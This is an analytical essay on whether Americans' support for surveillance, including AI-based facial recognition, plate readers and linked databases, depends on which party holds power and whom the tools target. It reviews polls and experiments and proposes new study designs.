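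The size of the bias depended on how people felt about the parties. In the second experiment, Phillips and colleagues asked respondents to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Those who felt equally warm towards both treated offenders from each party alike. Those whose ratings differed by about 25 points or more were more lenient towards their own side. The researchers didn't assign these feelings at random, so other differences between the respondents could explain the pattern.

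The design probably also made party affiliation less noticeable than it is in real disputes. Phillips and colleagues deliberately left the protest's cause vague, and the offender's party registration was one detail among several. In the experiments on sentencing and on protest repression, by contrast, the offender was protesting for or against something the respondent cared about. The four-month estimate may therefore be too low for someone arrested at the other side's rally.

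Druckman and colleagues report that earlier work by the political scientists Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood found partisans no more likely to endorse tear gas against protesters from the other side than against their own. That seems to conflict with the partisan bias Silver and Shi found in support for police repression, but the circumstances differed. Silver and Shi's respondents read that a protester had already caused an injury or a death, and riot gear doesn't hurt people the way tear gas does. The earlier work also predates several years of rising hostility between the parties.

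The same earlier work did find favouritism on other questions. Partisans were more willing to suppress hostile speech about their own party and to suppress investigations into it. The second result is more relevant to surveillance than the tear gas question, because investigators use phone records, location data and facial recognition. People may be unwilling to have opponents physically hurt and still want investigators to leave their own side alone.

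### Party beside the act

The table compares the effect of an offender's party with the effect of the offense. The last row compares white Democrats' predicted support for pardoning a vandal with all respondents' average support for pardoning a murderer, which was 4.6. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups.

| Outcome | Offender from the other party instead of one's own | A graver act |
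|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail (Phillips and colleagues) | 2.4 points higher | 37 points higher, mildest to gravest |
| Length of sentence (Phillips and colleagues) | About 4 months longer | More than 3 years longer, mildest to gravest |
| Support for a pardon, 0 to 100 (Druckman and colleagues) | 6.5 points lower | About 28 points lower, vandalism to murder |

The right-hand column depends on which acts the researchers chose. Party would have looked more important if they had compared graffiti with broken windows, and trivial if they had compared it with mass murder.

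Surveillance often begins before anyone has established that a person did anything wrong. Respondents deciding whether police should scan faces at a rally have no crime to weigh, such as a stabbing or arson, and can consider only the crowd's politics and their guess about how dangerous it is. Party could therefore matter more in judgements about monitoring than about sentences. To test this, researchers would have to vary both the group under surveillance and what its members are known to have done.

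## Who runs the system: support that changes with the party in power

Surveillance laws rarely name which political groups the authorities will watch, so people have to guess, partly from who is in power. In June 2026, with Donald Trump as president, 72% of US citizens were concerned that the government could use surveillance powers against political opponents or to suppress dissent, according to YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026). Someone with that worry may expect a programme to watch their own side under one president and the other side under the next.

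This makes it hard to tell whether support depends on who runs the system or on whom it targets. Suppose researchers ask Republicans about a programme that monitors a political group, and vary both the group and the administration in charge. The figures in this example are made up.

| Republicans who approve (invented) | Republican administration | Democratic administration |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing group | 40% | 35% |
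| Left-wing group | 65% | 60% |
| No group named | 60% | 40% |

When respondents know the target, a change of administration moves approval by only 5 points, which is the controller effect. When nobody names the target, they have to guess. If they think there is an 80% chance that a Republican administration would watch the left-wing group, and an 80% chance that a Democratic one would watch the right-wing group, approval is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40 = 60% under the Republican administration and 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 35 = 40% under the Democratic one. A poll that named no group would show a 20-point swing, of which 5 points come from the controller and 15 from respondents changing their guess about the target.

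Most real surveys resemble the bottom row. They can show that support shifts when the presidency changes parties, but not how much of the shift comes from people's guesses about who is targeted. Nearly all of them concern phone records, emails and general data collection, not AI tools.

### The National Security Agency under Bush and Obama

The best-known case involves the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. In January 2006, a few weeks after news broke that the agency was wiretapping without court approval under George W. Bush, ABC News and The Washington Post asked Americans whether this was an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting phone records on a huge scale under Barack Obama. Pew Research Center and the Post then asked 1,004 adults a similar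 question. Pew's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) compares the two results.

| Share calling the NSA's surveillance acceptable | January 2006 (Bush) | June 2013 (Obama) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 75% | 52% | −23 |
| Democrats | 37% | 64% | +27 |
| Independents | 44% | 53% | +9 |
| Everyone | 51% | 56% | +5 |

Overall support hardly changed, rising only as much as it had within January 2006, when the ABC/Post poll asked the wiretapping question twice and got 51% and then 56%. The shifts within each party are too large for sampling error to explain, although the 2013 figure for Republicans comes from only 224 people and has a margin of error of about 8 points.

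However, Media Nation's *Debunking the “partisan shifts” on surveillance* (2013) argued that the comparison was invalid because the two questions were different. In 2006 respondents heard that the agency was "secretly listening in on telephone calls and reading e-mails" without court approval. In 2013 they heard that it was getting "secret court orders to track telephone call records". A Democrat could consistently object to wiretaps without court approval and accept the tracking of call records under a court order.

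The questions also differed in who was targeted. The 2006 question was about people suspected of involvement with terrorism, and the 2013 question was about millions of Americans. This larger scale should have made the 2013 programme harder to accept, while court approval and the absence of eavesdropping should have made it easier. The wording could explain the whole reversal only if it pushed the parties in opposite directions, which could happen if Democrats cared most about the courts and Republicans cared most about limiting surveillance to suspects. Pew did find in a July 2013 wording experiment that mentioning court approval raised support.

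### How much of the swing survives

Some other questions changed little or not at all between the two presidents, so they are a fairer test. The swing in the table is the total change in the gap between the parties. In the first row, for example, Republicans went from 38 points ahead of Democrats to 12 points behind, a swing of 50 points.

| Question | Republicans | Democrats | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
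| NSA methods are acceptable (2006 and 2013, different wording) | 75% → 52% | 37% → 64% | 50 points |
| Approve of collecting phone records (2006 and 2013, similar wording) | 72% → 32% | 20% → 49% | 69 |
| Investigating threats matters more than privacy (2006 and 2013, same wording) | 84% → 62% | 51% → 69% | 40 |
| Government should be able to monitor everyone's email (2002 and 2013, same wording) | 53% → 45% | 41% → 53% | 20 |

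The phone records figures come from Gallup's *More Americans Disapprove Than Approve of Government Collecting Phone Records* (2006) and *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013). Both polls described a federal agency that obtained records from telephone companies as part of its efforts to investigate terrorism, and neither mentioned courts. The 2013 question added internet communications, which may have reduced support for the programme but can't explain why approval among Democrats rose by 29 points.

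Pollsters asked whether investigating threats or protecting privacy mattered more, without mentioning phones, courts or the NSA. In January 2006, 84% of Republicans chose investigating threats and Democrats split about evenly, according to an ABC News analysis reprinted by Banderas News (2006). By June 2013, Democrats had moved 18 points towards investigation and Republicans 22 points towards privacy, according to the Post's *Most Americans back NSA tracking phone records, prioritize probes over privacy* (Cohen, 2013).

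The email question gives the weakest result. Only 743 people answered it in 2013, so the 8-point fall among Republicans could be due to chance. The earlier survey was also taken in July 2002, less than a year after the September 11 attacks, so the president was not the only thing that had changed by 2013.

In 2006 the parties were also divided over surveillance that did not involve eavesdropping. In May of that year Fox News (2006) asked 900 registered voters about a programme that collected phone records without listening to the calls, and 75% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats supported it. The split over wiretapping four months earlier was almost the same. The public as a whole, however, was more willing to accept the collection of phone records. In an ABC/Post poll that same month 63% accepted it, more than had accepted wiretapping in any ABC/Post poll that year. Compared with that 63%,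 the 56% of June 2013 is a small fall in support rather than a small rise.

Democrats were also more supportive than Republicans in 2013 when the question did not mention the courts. Support was 73% among Democrats and 49% among Republicans in ABC News' *Most Back NSA Surveillance Efforts* (2013), and 58% and 45% in a mid-June poll by Pew Research Center (2013).

Media Nation was right that the famous figures don't measure the same thing, so the 23- and 27-point shifts are not reliable estimates of the effect of a change of president. The reversal still appears in better comparisons, with a swing of 40 points on a question with identical wording and a larger one on Gallup's closely matched questions.

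The cause of this shift is harder to identify. The polls were seven years apart and sampled different people, and some Americans changed party between them. In Gallup's *Examining Americans' Attitudes About the NSA Surveillance Program*, Frank Newport suggested that partisans assume a programme must be fine if their own president is running it. That would be an effect of who controls the programme, but none of these polls included a question about whom people expected the agency to watch, so expectations about targets may also have played a part.

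Support among Democrats also fell while Obama was in office. According to Pew Research Center (2014), 58% approved in June 2013, but by January 2014, after seven months of further news about the NSA, 46% approved and 48% disapproved. The parties were also much closer together in 2013 than in 2006. *Partisanship in Everything* (2013), published on the political scientists' blog Good Authority, attributed this to leaders of both parties backing the programme, which suggests that the effect of the party in power depends partly on what politicians say.

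### From Trump to Biden and back

Goetzen, Dooley and Redmiles (2021), in *Ctrl-Shift*, repeated a question with identical wording before and after the next change of party in power. Their research produced the 9-point gaps that Scientific American reported. They started from a June 2019 Pew survey, in which 2,012 people answered the questions about government. They then put the same questions to 1,138 people in May and June 2020 and to 1,537 others in June 2021, through Cint, a commercial survey panel. One question was whether it was acceptable, with "unsure" as an option, for the government to be "collecting data about all Americans" to assess who might be a terrorist threat.

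After adjusting for age, gender, race, ethnicity and education, the researchers found that Republicans in 2020 had 1.43 times the odds of Democrats of accepting the data collection. If 40% of Democrats had accepted it, for instance, about 49% of Republicans would have. By 2021 the ratio had fallen by about half, to an implied value of roughly 0.74, so Republicans had become less accepting than Democrats. Overall acceptance didn't change significantly over that year, so the reversal didn't show in the total, just as the earlier one hadn't shown in the NSA totals.

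The question named all Americans as the target both times, so the change in support seems to come from who runs the system. But the wording also had the government deciding who might be a threat, and respondents may have expected a Trump administration to pick out different people than a Biden administration would.

The same surveys also asked about a fitness app that shares its users' data with medical researchers, which doesn't involve the government. The parties didn't differ significantly on it in 2019 or 2020, but by 2021 Republicans' odds of accepting it were only about half those of Democrats. Something other than the presidency, perhaps the politics of the pandemic, seems to have made Republicans warier of sharing data in general. That may account for part of their shift on the terrorism question, but not for Democrats becoming more accepting. Goetzen and colleagues say that their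 analysis can't establish causes. The 2019 figures also came from a different panel, so the comparison between 2020 and 2021 is more reliable.

A poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, fits the same pattern. AP-NORC interviewed 1,729 adults on August 12–16, 2021, when Joe Biden had been president for nearly seven months. *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (AP-NORC, 2021) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to oppose the government monitoring communications within the United States without a warrant: 74% versus 62% for phone calls, 70% versus 59% for text messages, 67% versus 60% for emails and 59% versus 46% for internet searches. Most people in both parties opposed each kind of monitoring, except that fewer than half of Democrats opposed monitoring internet searches. Taken alone, the gap between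 the parties shows only which was more opposed at the time.

Under Trump in 2025, the order was reversed, with Republicans more supportive than Democrats. YouGov found that 36% of Republicans, 21% of Democrats and 24% of all respondents thought that collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data was justified to combat terrorism and crime. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says* (2013) reported that 22% had called the collection of phone records justified when YouGov asked a similar question in June 2013, under Obama. In 2026 the figure was 20%. Overall support was similar in all three years, despite several changes of president.

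Three more questions, two from Pew and one from AP-NORC, show how the parties' views of government change with the president, although none of them asks about approval of a particular surveillance measure:

| Question | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about how the government uses people's data (2019 and 2023, Trump to Biden) | 63% → 77% | No change |
| Great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies (2024 and 2026, Biden to Trump) | 26% → 49% | 72% → 41% |
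| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (2024 and 2026, Biden to Trump) | 70% → 61% | 54% → 74% |

Pew Research Center (2023) found that worry about data use had risen from 64% to 71% overall, and Newsweek's *Republicans Increasingly Worried About How Government Uses Their Data* (2023) gave the split by party. The figures on trust are from AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), and those on AI are from Pew Research Center (2026).

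Pew's AI survey also asked about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, which is a useful comparison because no president runs those companies. Distrust of them still fell by 7 points among Republicans and rose by 6 among Democrats. Subtracting these shifts from the ones for government leaves 14 points for Democrats and 2 for Republicans. This may remove too much, since some people probably see the big AI companies as close to the Trump administration. Even so, the change of president seems to have mattered more to Democrats in this survey.

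### An experiment on who gives the warning

The strongest counter-evidence comes from an experiment on threats from China. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) surveyed 3,281 US adults in October 2023. They read that a think tank considered the risk of conflict with China higher than at any time since the end of the Cold War, and that China was spying on US citizens and could launch cyberattacks on power grids. The text described the think tank as non-partisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning, chosen at random. The hypothesis was that people would give up more liberty when the warning came from their own side.

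Respondents then answered six questions on seven-point scales. The questions covered banning some social media platforms, having the authorities inspect social media content more often, prosecuting people who use banned foreign software, barring people with foreign ties from office, letting the president ignore the Supreme Court on national security, and limiting immigration from unfriendly countries.

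The think tank's politics made no significant difference to the average answer on any of them. Of 12 comparisons between Republicans' and Democrats' reactions to a partisan label, 3 showed statistically significant differences. Two were in the expected direction, both when the warning came from a Democratic-leaning think tank. Republicans still favoured platform bans slightly more than Democrats did, but the gap shrank by about two-thirds. Their support for content inspection went from nearly equal to Democrats' to clearly lower. The third difference was in the opposite direction, as a warning from a Republican-leaning think tank made Republicans less willing, relative to Democrats, to let the president ignore the court.

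This result is evidence against the idea that people will give up liberties whenever their own side warns of a threat. It is much weaker evidence about whether support depends on who controls the system, because the experiment varied who gave the warning, not who would use the new powers. Biden was president in every version. Bin Oslan also acknowledges that a think tank is a weak partisan signal. The party clearly mattered in the German study, where politicians from a named party proposed the surveillance themselves.

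The odd result on the Supreme Court may even point to a controller effect. Bin Oslan suggests that any mention of a party probably reminded respondents that a Democrat held the presidency, making Democrats more willing to extend the government's powers and Republicans less willing. The answers on content inspection fit this explanation. With a non-partisan think tank, Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same average rating, but with either partisan label, Republicans' average was 0.3 to 0.5 points below Democrats'. Since this explanation came after the results, it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

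### A design that would separate the two effects

Researchers could turn the invented table at the start into a real experiment. Each respondent would read about one monitoring programme, and a computer would choose the administration in charge (Republican or Democratic) and the target (a left-wing group, a right-wing group or no named group). All six versions would describe the same tool, such as facial recognition, and the same legal safeguard. The versions that name a group would also give the same account of what its members had done.

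The versions that name a group would measure the controller effect, because the target stays the same while the administration changes. The versions that don't would measure the whole swing in support that ordinary polls pick up. The difference between the two is the part of the swing that comes from people guessing whom the programme will target. Researchers could check this by asking people afterwards whom they had expected it to watch.

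Such a study would have to be large. With 500 people from each party reading each version, or 6,000 in all, the margin of error would be about 4 points for the controller effect within one party and about 8 points for the part due to guessing. A controller effect of 5 points would be barely detectable. The China experiment had about 2,500 Democrats and Republicans spread over three versions.

Respondents would also know who was really president and might not take an imaginary administration seriously. Asking about the next administration shortly before a close election would help, since either party could plausibly be in charge. Researchers could also interview the same people before and after a real change of president, which would show whether individuals change their minds or the parties' membership changes. Some respondents would read about a named target and others would not. A question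 about data use by private companies would help separate the effect of the presidency from a general change in mood. The next scheduled chance to do this is January 2029, if the Republicans lose the 2028 election, and the first interviews would have to take place before then.

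## What people say about facial recognition, plate readers and linked databases

Most evidence on AI tools comes from polls that ask about a tool in general or list possible uses. One experiment came closer to testing whether the target matters by telling some respondents that the system could identify people who had joined a protest.

### A database that can find protesters

Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, surveyed 2,462 people in Russia by phone in October 2022. A month earlier, they had surveyed 1,000 people online in each of Estonia, Germany, Turkey and the United States. The surveys described a "unified state digital archive" that would store data about all citizens and make it easier to deal with the government. The authorities could combine it with other data, such as security camera footage, to find and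 prosecute people who violated law and order. Karpa, in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, describes the same system as joining facial recognition, video surveillance and government databases.

Each respondent got one of four versions, chosen at random. One gave no example of an offence. Another said that someone who broke a playground bench could be banned from public transport, and a third said the same about someone who took part in an unauthorised protest. The fourth gave both examples.

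In Russia, 70.1% approved of the system when the text gave no example, 67.3% when the example was the broken bench, and only 45.9% when it was the protest. All anti-government protests in Russia are unauthorised, so "unauthorised protest" there means political dissent. The vandal and the protester faced the same punishment, so the 21-point difference comes from who would be punished and what they had done. Among people who read both examples, support was 59.6%, perhaps because the vandal made the system look less like a tool of repression. The protest example also lowered support significantly in Estonia, Germany and Turkey.

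When the text gave no example, 45.9% of Americans approved of the system, compared with 65.9% to 74.8% of people in the other four countries. Approval was about 41% among Americans who read the protest example, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. About 250 people read each version, so the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points. The survey could have missed a moderate effect, but probably not one as large as Russia's.

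American support also varied by age. Among people who read about the protest, 33% of those under 30 approved, compared with 51% of those over 60. Older Americans were more supportive when the system could identify protesters than when it couldn't, a pattern not found in any other country. Karpa's explanation is that Americans who grew up with climate strikes and Black Lives Matter can imagine the system being used on them.

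Liberals and conservatives approved at almost the same rate, 43% and 40%. Karpa suggests that each side pictured different protesters, and that Democrats may have thought of the Capitol riot and Republicans of Black Lives Matter.

That explanation is plausible, but Karpa offers it only as a possibility, and the experiment doesn't test it because the text never named a movement. Liberals and conservatives would also give similar answers if they cared equally about the right to protest, or if few of them thought about parties at all. Naming the movement should push the two sides apart if Karpa is right, but change little if one of the other explanations is. The sample is also too small to show that the sides agree. If liberals and conservatives each made up a third of the people who read about the protest, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 15 points.

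If the two sides pictured different protesters, the 41% overstates support for using the system on any particular movement, as the invented question about "extremists" did.

The same wording might also get a different result today. Karpa cites data from America's Political Pulse, a survey project by Westwood and Lelkes, on support for someone who protests against the opposing party without a permit. In late 2022, about 30% of each party supported this. By late 2025, with Trump in office, over 40% of Democrats and under 20% of Republicans did. People who read about an unauthorised protest now may find it easier to guess which side is protesting.

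### Suspects, voters and crowds

RAND researchers surveyed Americans for the Department of Homeland Security in 2021, according to RAND's *Americans Need to Know How the Government Will Use AI* (2024). *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (Boudreaux, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,841 adults about four technologies: facial recognition, plate readers, phone location data and software that estimates risk. Support was similar across the four but varied widely with the purpose. The table gives some of the results for facial recognition.

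| What the US government would use facial recognition for | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a crime suspect | 79% | 6% |
| Screen large public events for suspected terrorists | 61% | 15% |
| Identify airport travellers | 53% | 17% |
| Identify someone suspected of breaking immigration law | 42% | 30% |
| Identify people at voting locations | 37% | 42% |
| Identify people at protests and demonstrations | 33% | 39% |
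| Identify people in public spaces such as parks or stadiums | 33% | 38% |
| Determine whether someone appears likely to commit a crime | 23% | 47% |

Support for facial recognition was 28 points higher when the question was about suspected terrorists at a public event than when it was about identifying people in parks and stadiums. Respondents seem to have judged the measure by who the government was looking for, even though the software has to scan everyone in the crowd in both cases.

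People were as willing to let the government identify protesters as to let it identify visitors to a park, so they seem to have objected mainly to identifying people who weren't suspected of anything. But this result is an average over both parties, and the question didn't say what the protest was about, so the average could hide opposite double standards in the two parties.

Many of these opinions are weakly held. About 40% of the answers on whether the benefits of facial recognition outweigh its risks were neutral or ambiguous. People without a settled view may be more easily swayed by the mention of a group they fear or dislike.

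Kugler (2023), in *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition*, found a similar pattern in three surveys of Americans. Each survey described a government use of facial recognition in a few sentences and asked people how comfortable they were with it, from 1 to 4. The scale had no midpoint, so everyone had to lean one way. Kugler (2024), in *What Does the Public Think About Government Use of Facial Recognition?*, gives the share who leaned towards comfort:

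| Use of facial recognition | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Searching a city for a missing child | 82% |
| Identifying a homicide suspect | 78% |
| Identifying a car thief | 72% |
| Searching a marathon crowd for people with outstanding warrants | 54% |
| Enforcing jaywalking laws with traffic cameras | 41% |
| A mayor monitoring an opponent's political rally | 39% |
| Sending adverts and donation requests to people who attended a show in a park | 37% |
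| Monitoring people at an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting | 37% |

People were about as uncomfortable with the mayor's surveillance of a rival, an open abuse of power, as they were with adverts sent to an audience in a park. Nearly four in ten were comfortable with the mayor's conduct. Kugler's summary of the scenario doesn't give either politician a party, so some of these respondents may have imagined a mayor they supported.

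In another of Kugler's surveys, telling people that facial recognition worked poorly, rather than well, made them only slightly less comfortable with it. In the third, respondents read about a car theft or a homicide and considered three ways police could use the technology: to identify the suspect from an image, to find the suspect by scanning every public camera in the city, or to trace everywhere the suspect had been for a week. Between 63% and 74% were comfortable with each combination of crime and method, so once there was a suspect, comfort differed little between checking one image and tracing a week of movements.

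It therefore matters a great deal who counts as a "suspect", and that category can expand. Kugler warns that an ordinary street protest may break several minor laws, such as those against blocking traffic, and that police could use these offences as a pretext for scanning a generally law-abiding crowd. People who dislike a movement may also be quicker to see its members as suspects. Scanning a protest would then shift from the kind of use that a third of people support to the kind that more than three-quarters support, without any change in the technology.

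*Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* reports that 81–83% of Londoners surveyed supported police use of live facial recognition for serious crimes, 55% for minor crimes and less than half for nuisance behaviour.

Support for using facial recognition to monitor protests also varies between surveys. Pew Research Center (2022) found that majorities in every racial and ethnic group it compared favoured police use, whereas only 33% of respondents in Boudreaux and colleagues' survey supported use by the US government. The difference in who would use the technology may explain part of the gap. Another 28% of Boudreaux and colleagues' respondents took neither side, and some of them might have accepted the practice if pressed to choose.

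### Police as the target

In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues ran an experiment that varied the target of an AI tool. Between November 2021 and January 2022, 4,198 Americans read about a law enforcement agency, either the local sheriff's office or the FBI, that was considering an AI tool. Some read that the tool would predict where crime was likely to occur so that the agency could send officers there, and others read that it would review cases to detect misconduct by officers. Some versions added that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully, but this information made no difference to support.

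On average, people supported the two tools equally. The parties' preferences differed, however, as the average ratings on a five-point scale show.

| | Predicting crime | Detecting police misconduct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrats | 2.99 | 3.08 | −0.09 |
| Strong Republicans | 2.70 | 2.58 | +0.12 |

Republicans were relatively more supportive of the tool aimed at the public, and Democrats of the tool aimed at the police. These preferences cancel out in the average, as in the invented table at the start, but the two differences add up to only 0.21 points, about a twentieth of the scale's range. The tools also do different jobs, so people may have been reacting to the job rather than the target.

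Strong Democrats rated both tools higher than strong Republicans did, even though Democrats felt much less warmly towards the police. Schiff and colleagues suggest that Democrats may be more favourable to AI, or may expect less bias from software than from officers.

The choice of agency mattered more. People trusted a sheriff's office to use the tool responsibly more than they trusted the FBI, by 0.27 points on the five-point scale. Much of this gap came from Republicans, whose trust was about 0.6 points higher for the sheriff, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less than the FBI. Joe Biden was president at the time, and most American sheriffs are Republicans, so this may be a controller effect. It may also be a preference for local government, since independents favoured the sheriff too. The choice of agency had a much smaller effect on support for the tool itself, which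 averaged 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI.

A more recent survey, reported in the August 2026 conference paper *Who Trusts the Algorithm?*, found the opposite political pattern. It asked 952 people recruited online about thirteen police uses of AI. Conservatives were more supportive of all thirteen, and political orientation predicted support better than anything else the survey measured, including race and how often people used AI themselves. If the change is due to which party holds the presidency, conservatives' support may fall again under a Democrat. But the two surveys also differed in their samples, the tools they described, and whether they compared parties or ideologies.

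### Learning about repression in China

Karpa and Rochlitz cite earlier research in which about 80% of Chinese respondents approved of social credit systems, which reward and punish behaviour. They found 78.1% approval of government by algorithm in Kazakhstan in March 2025. These figures may partly reflect what people know about a system's targets. In a 2022 experiment by Xu and colleagues, which Karpa and Rochlitz used as a model, approval of social credit fell significantly once Chinese respondents learned that it could be used for repression.

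Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, asked about several tools together. In spring 2023 they surveyed 2,133 Chinese internet users, most of them under 40, in two separate samples. Everyone read that cameras, facial recognition and phone tracking helped to catch criminals and control the pandemic. One group also read that the state used these tools to collect and analyse citizens' daily activities, another that it had used them against people it saw as threats, and a third read both statements. The examples of repression were real cases from Chinese state media. Officials had used health codes, the phone passes that controlled movement during the pandemic, to stop people from withdrawing money from their banks, and had used cameras to watch property owners who took collective action to defend their rights.

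Respondents then rated four tools from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

| Tool | Average support | Effect of learning about repression |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | −0.11 |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | −0.12 |
| Tracking a phone's location | about 2.7 | −0.16 |
| Monitoring what people do on their phones | about 2.2 | −0.18 |

Learning about targeted repression lowered support for all four tools, especially for monitoring phone use, where the drop was largest. The general statement about collecting everyone's data had smaller effects, and its effect on support for public cameras wasn't statistically significant. Chen and Zhan suggest that Chinese citizens are used to mass monitoring but less familiar with its use against particular people.

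The effects were small, at 4–6% of the scale's range, and support depended far more on the tool. Support for public cameras stayed high even among people who had just read about officials using them against property owners. But respondents may have been cautious about criticising the state, in which case the real effects are larger. They had also just lived through years of health codes, so some of the information was probably not new to them.

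The Chinese experiments therefore show a target effect that doesn't depend on partisan rivalry. People objected when they learned that the targets included ordinary citizens with a grievance. In the United States, the same kind of information might have opposite effects on people who sympathise with the targets and people who don't.

Karpa and Rochlitz cite a 2022 study by Peng in which Americans with libertarian views were more critical of facial recognition than those with right-wing authoritarian views. When Peng told respondents that the technology could be biased against some demographic groups, support fell regardless of their politics.

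### Where the parties stand now

Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) reports that general support for facial recognition among registered voters in the United States rose from 42% in June 2019 to 48% in August 2025. Majorities approved of its use by airport security, national security agencies and law enforcement.

Republicans were 6 points more supportive than Democrats in 2019 and 12 points more in 2025. Trump was president both times, so a change in the party in power can't explain the wider gap. The gap may have widened partly by chance. Each poll had about 2,000 respondents, and if a third were Republicans and a third were Democrats, the margin of error on the 6-point change is about 7 points.

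ID Tech Wire's *Are Democrats and Republicans That Far Apart on Facial Recognition?* reports Pew data from November 2021, under Biden, in which 48% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats thought the police should use facial recognition. The trade publication speculated that the gap might have been wider under a Republican president. If support for facial recognition had followed the presidency as closely as support for collecting data to fight terrorism did, Republicans would have been the less supportive party. But the question was about the police, and most people probably don't think of their local police as working for the president.

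Plate readers have provoked more opposition. The best-known ones in the United States come from the company Flock, and by September 2026 they had been in the news because officers had misused them and police had used them to search for a woman who had had an abortion. Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 registered voters, with extra interviews among some minority groups, conducted on September 10–14. It found that 62% were concerned about the cameras, including 66% of Democrats, 55% of Republicans and 70% of independents. Opponents of police use outnumbered supporters by 23 points, with 17% unsure, which implies that about 53% were opposed and 30% in favor.

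Global Strategy Group, which conducted the poll, works for progressive clients. Navigator publishes political messaging advice alongside its polls, and one poll question set public safety against "constant surveillance" of "millions of innocent Americans". That wording probably raised the share who sided with privacy, which was 55%. The sponsor's politics less easily explain the finding that most Republicans were concerned, but an independent pollster would need to confirm it.

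The 11-point gap between the parties on plate readers is much smaller than the 43-point gap YouGov found on monitoring activists. One reason may be that the cameras record every driver. The most common worries in the Navigator poll were that the cameras could collect information on people without their consent or on people who weren't suspected of a crime, and that the government could track where people go each day. People with those worries are thinking of themselves as targets, which fits the German experiment in which support fell when surveillance covered every citizen.

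But Republicans were divided. Those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement were the only partisan group in which more people supported police use of the cameras (46%) than opposed it (40%). It's unclear from the poll whether they saw less danger in the cameras or expected the police to use them on other people.

Younger people were also more concerned about the cameras (69% of Generation Z, compared with 56% of baby boomers). In a local survey by Florida State University (2025), residents under 30 were less supportive of plate readers and facial recognition, and those over 65 were more supportive of police technology in general. But Kugler found that younger people were, if anything, slightly more comfortable with facial recognition. Many of his questions were about finding suspects and checking identities, so young people may object mainly to the recording of people who aren't suspected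 of anything.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no known experiment has randomly varied the political party of the people an AI system watches. The claim that Americans apply a partisan double standard to AI surveillance is therefore an inference from studies of older forms of surveillance and of policing and punishment.

The nearest design is a conjoint experiment from Germany, which Karpa and Rochlitz (2026) report in *Technology and Liberty*. In it, 3,165 people repeatedly chose between imaginary surveillance systems that varied in whom they monitored and in their procedural safeguards. People who were worse off, or who believed that one group can gain only at another's expense, were more willing to have everyone watched, although Karpa and Rochlitz had expected them to be choosier about targets. People who believed that effort should determine economic success preferred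 surveillance of welfare recipients and immigrants, regardless of their own economic position.

Some beliefs affect how much surveillance people accept, and others affect whom they want it used on. Party affiliation could do either. Republicans' higher support for facial recognition in the 2025 poll might mean that they accept more surveillance of everyone, including other Republicans, or that they expect its targets to be people they distrust. A poll that names no target can't show which is true.

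A modest change to Karpa and Rochlitz's first experiment would test whether support depends on the protesters' politics. Instead of "an unauthorised protest", half the respondents would read about an unauthorised protest by Trump supporters and half about one by Trump's opponents, with the same offence and punishment. Detecting a 10-point difference in support between the two versions within each party would take about 1,500 Democrats and Republicans in total. Researchers could also vary whether the system identifies everyone at the protest or only people wanted for a crime. The protesters' politics might matter much less when the cameras search only for wanted people, because respondents could then consider the crime as well as who is protesting.

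## Why the target changes people's judgement

People may judge the same measure differently for different targets because they think one group is more dangerous, or because they could be watched themselves. They may also dislike the other party, see the same facts differently, or picture different people when they hear a vague word. Several of these reasons can apply at once. The differences between them matter because it can be reasonable to watch a group more closely when it is more dangerous, but doing so out of dislike is a double standard.

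Suppose someone approves of monitoring a group when p × H is greater than C, where p is their estimate of the chance that the group will cause serious harm that monitoring could prevent, H is how bad that harm would be, and C is how bad they consider the loss of privacy. If H is 100 and C is 2, they approve whenever p is above 2%. A Democrat who puts p at 3% for a right-wing group and 1% for a left-wing one approves of monitoring only the right-wing group. A Republican with the opposite estimates approves of monitoring only the left-wing group. Both follow the same rule, so neither has a double standard, although at least one of them is wrong about the danger.

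People would worry less about the harm of surveillance when they dislike the target, because they care less about an opponent's privacy than a friend's. They would worry more if they might be watched themselves. Politics could also affect how dangerous a group seems by changing what people think they saw it do. If the target is described vaguely, two people may apply the same rule to different groups. Most experiments that test these ideas concern protests or democratic norms, not AI tools.

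### Whether one group is more dangerous

Some evidence supports the charitable explanation that people respond to danger. Norwegians accepted more wiretapping of both radical Muslims and right-wing extremists. In an American experiment, lower estimates of the chance of a terrorist attack reduced support for antiterrorism policies.

To test this reading, researchers have to hold the danger constant, usually by keeping the target's actions the same. The protesters in Silver and Shi's study threw the same rock, Phillips and colleagues could compare offenders who had committed the same act, and the German respondents read about the same explosion. Reimer (2025) asked people to judge identical protest actions, such as blocking a road, on behalf of opposing causes. They sometimes found the action more acceptable when they agreed with the cause. Conservatives were somewhat more accepting of protesters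 who wanted to restrict abortion than of those who didn't, but they found protests for and against defunding the police equally unacceptable.

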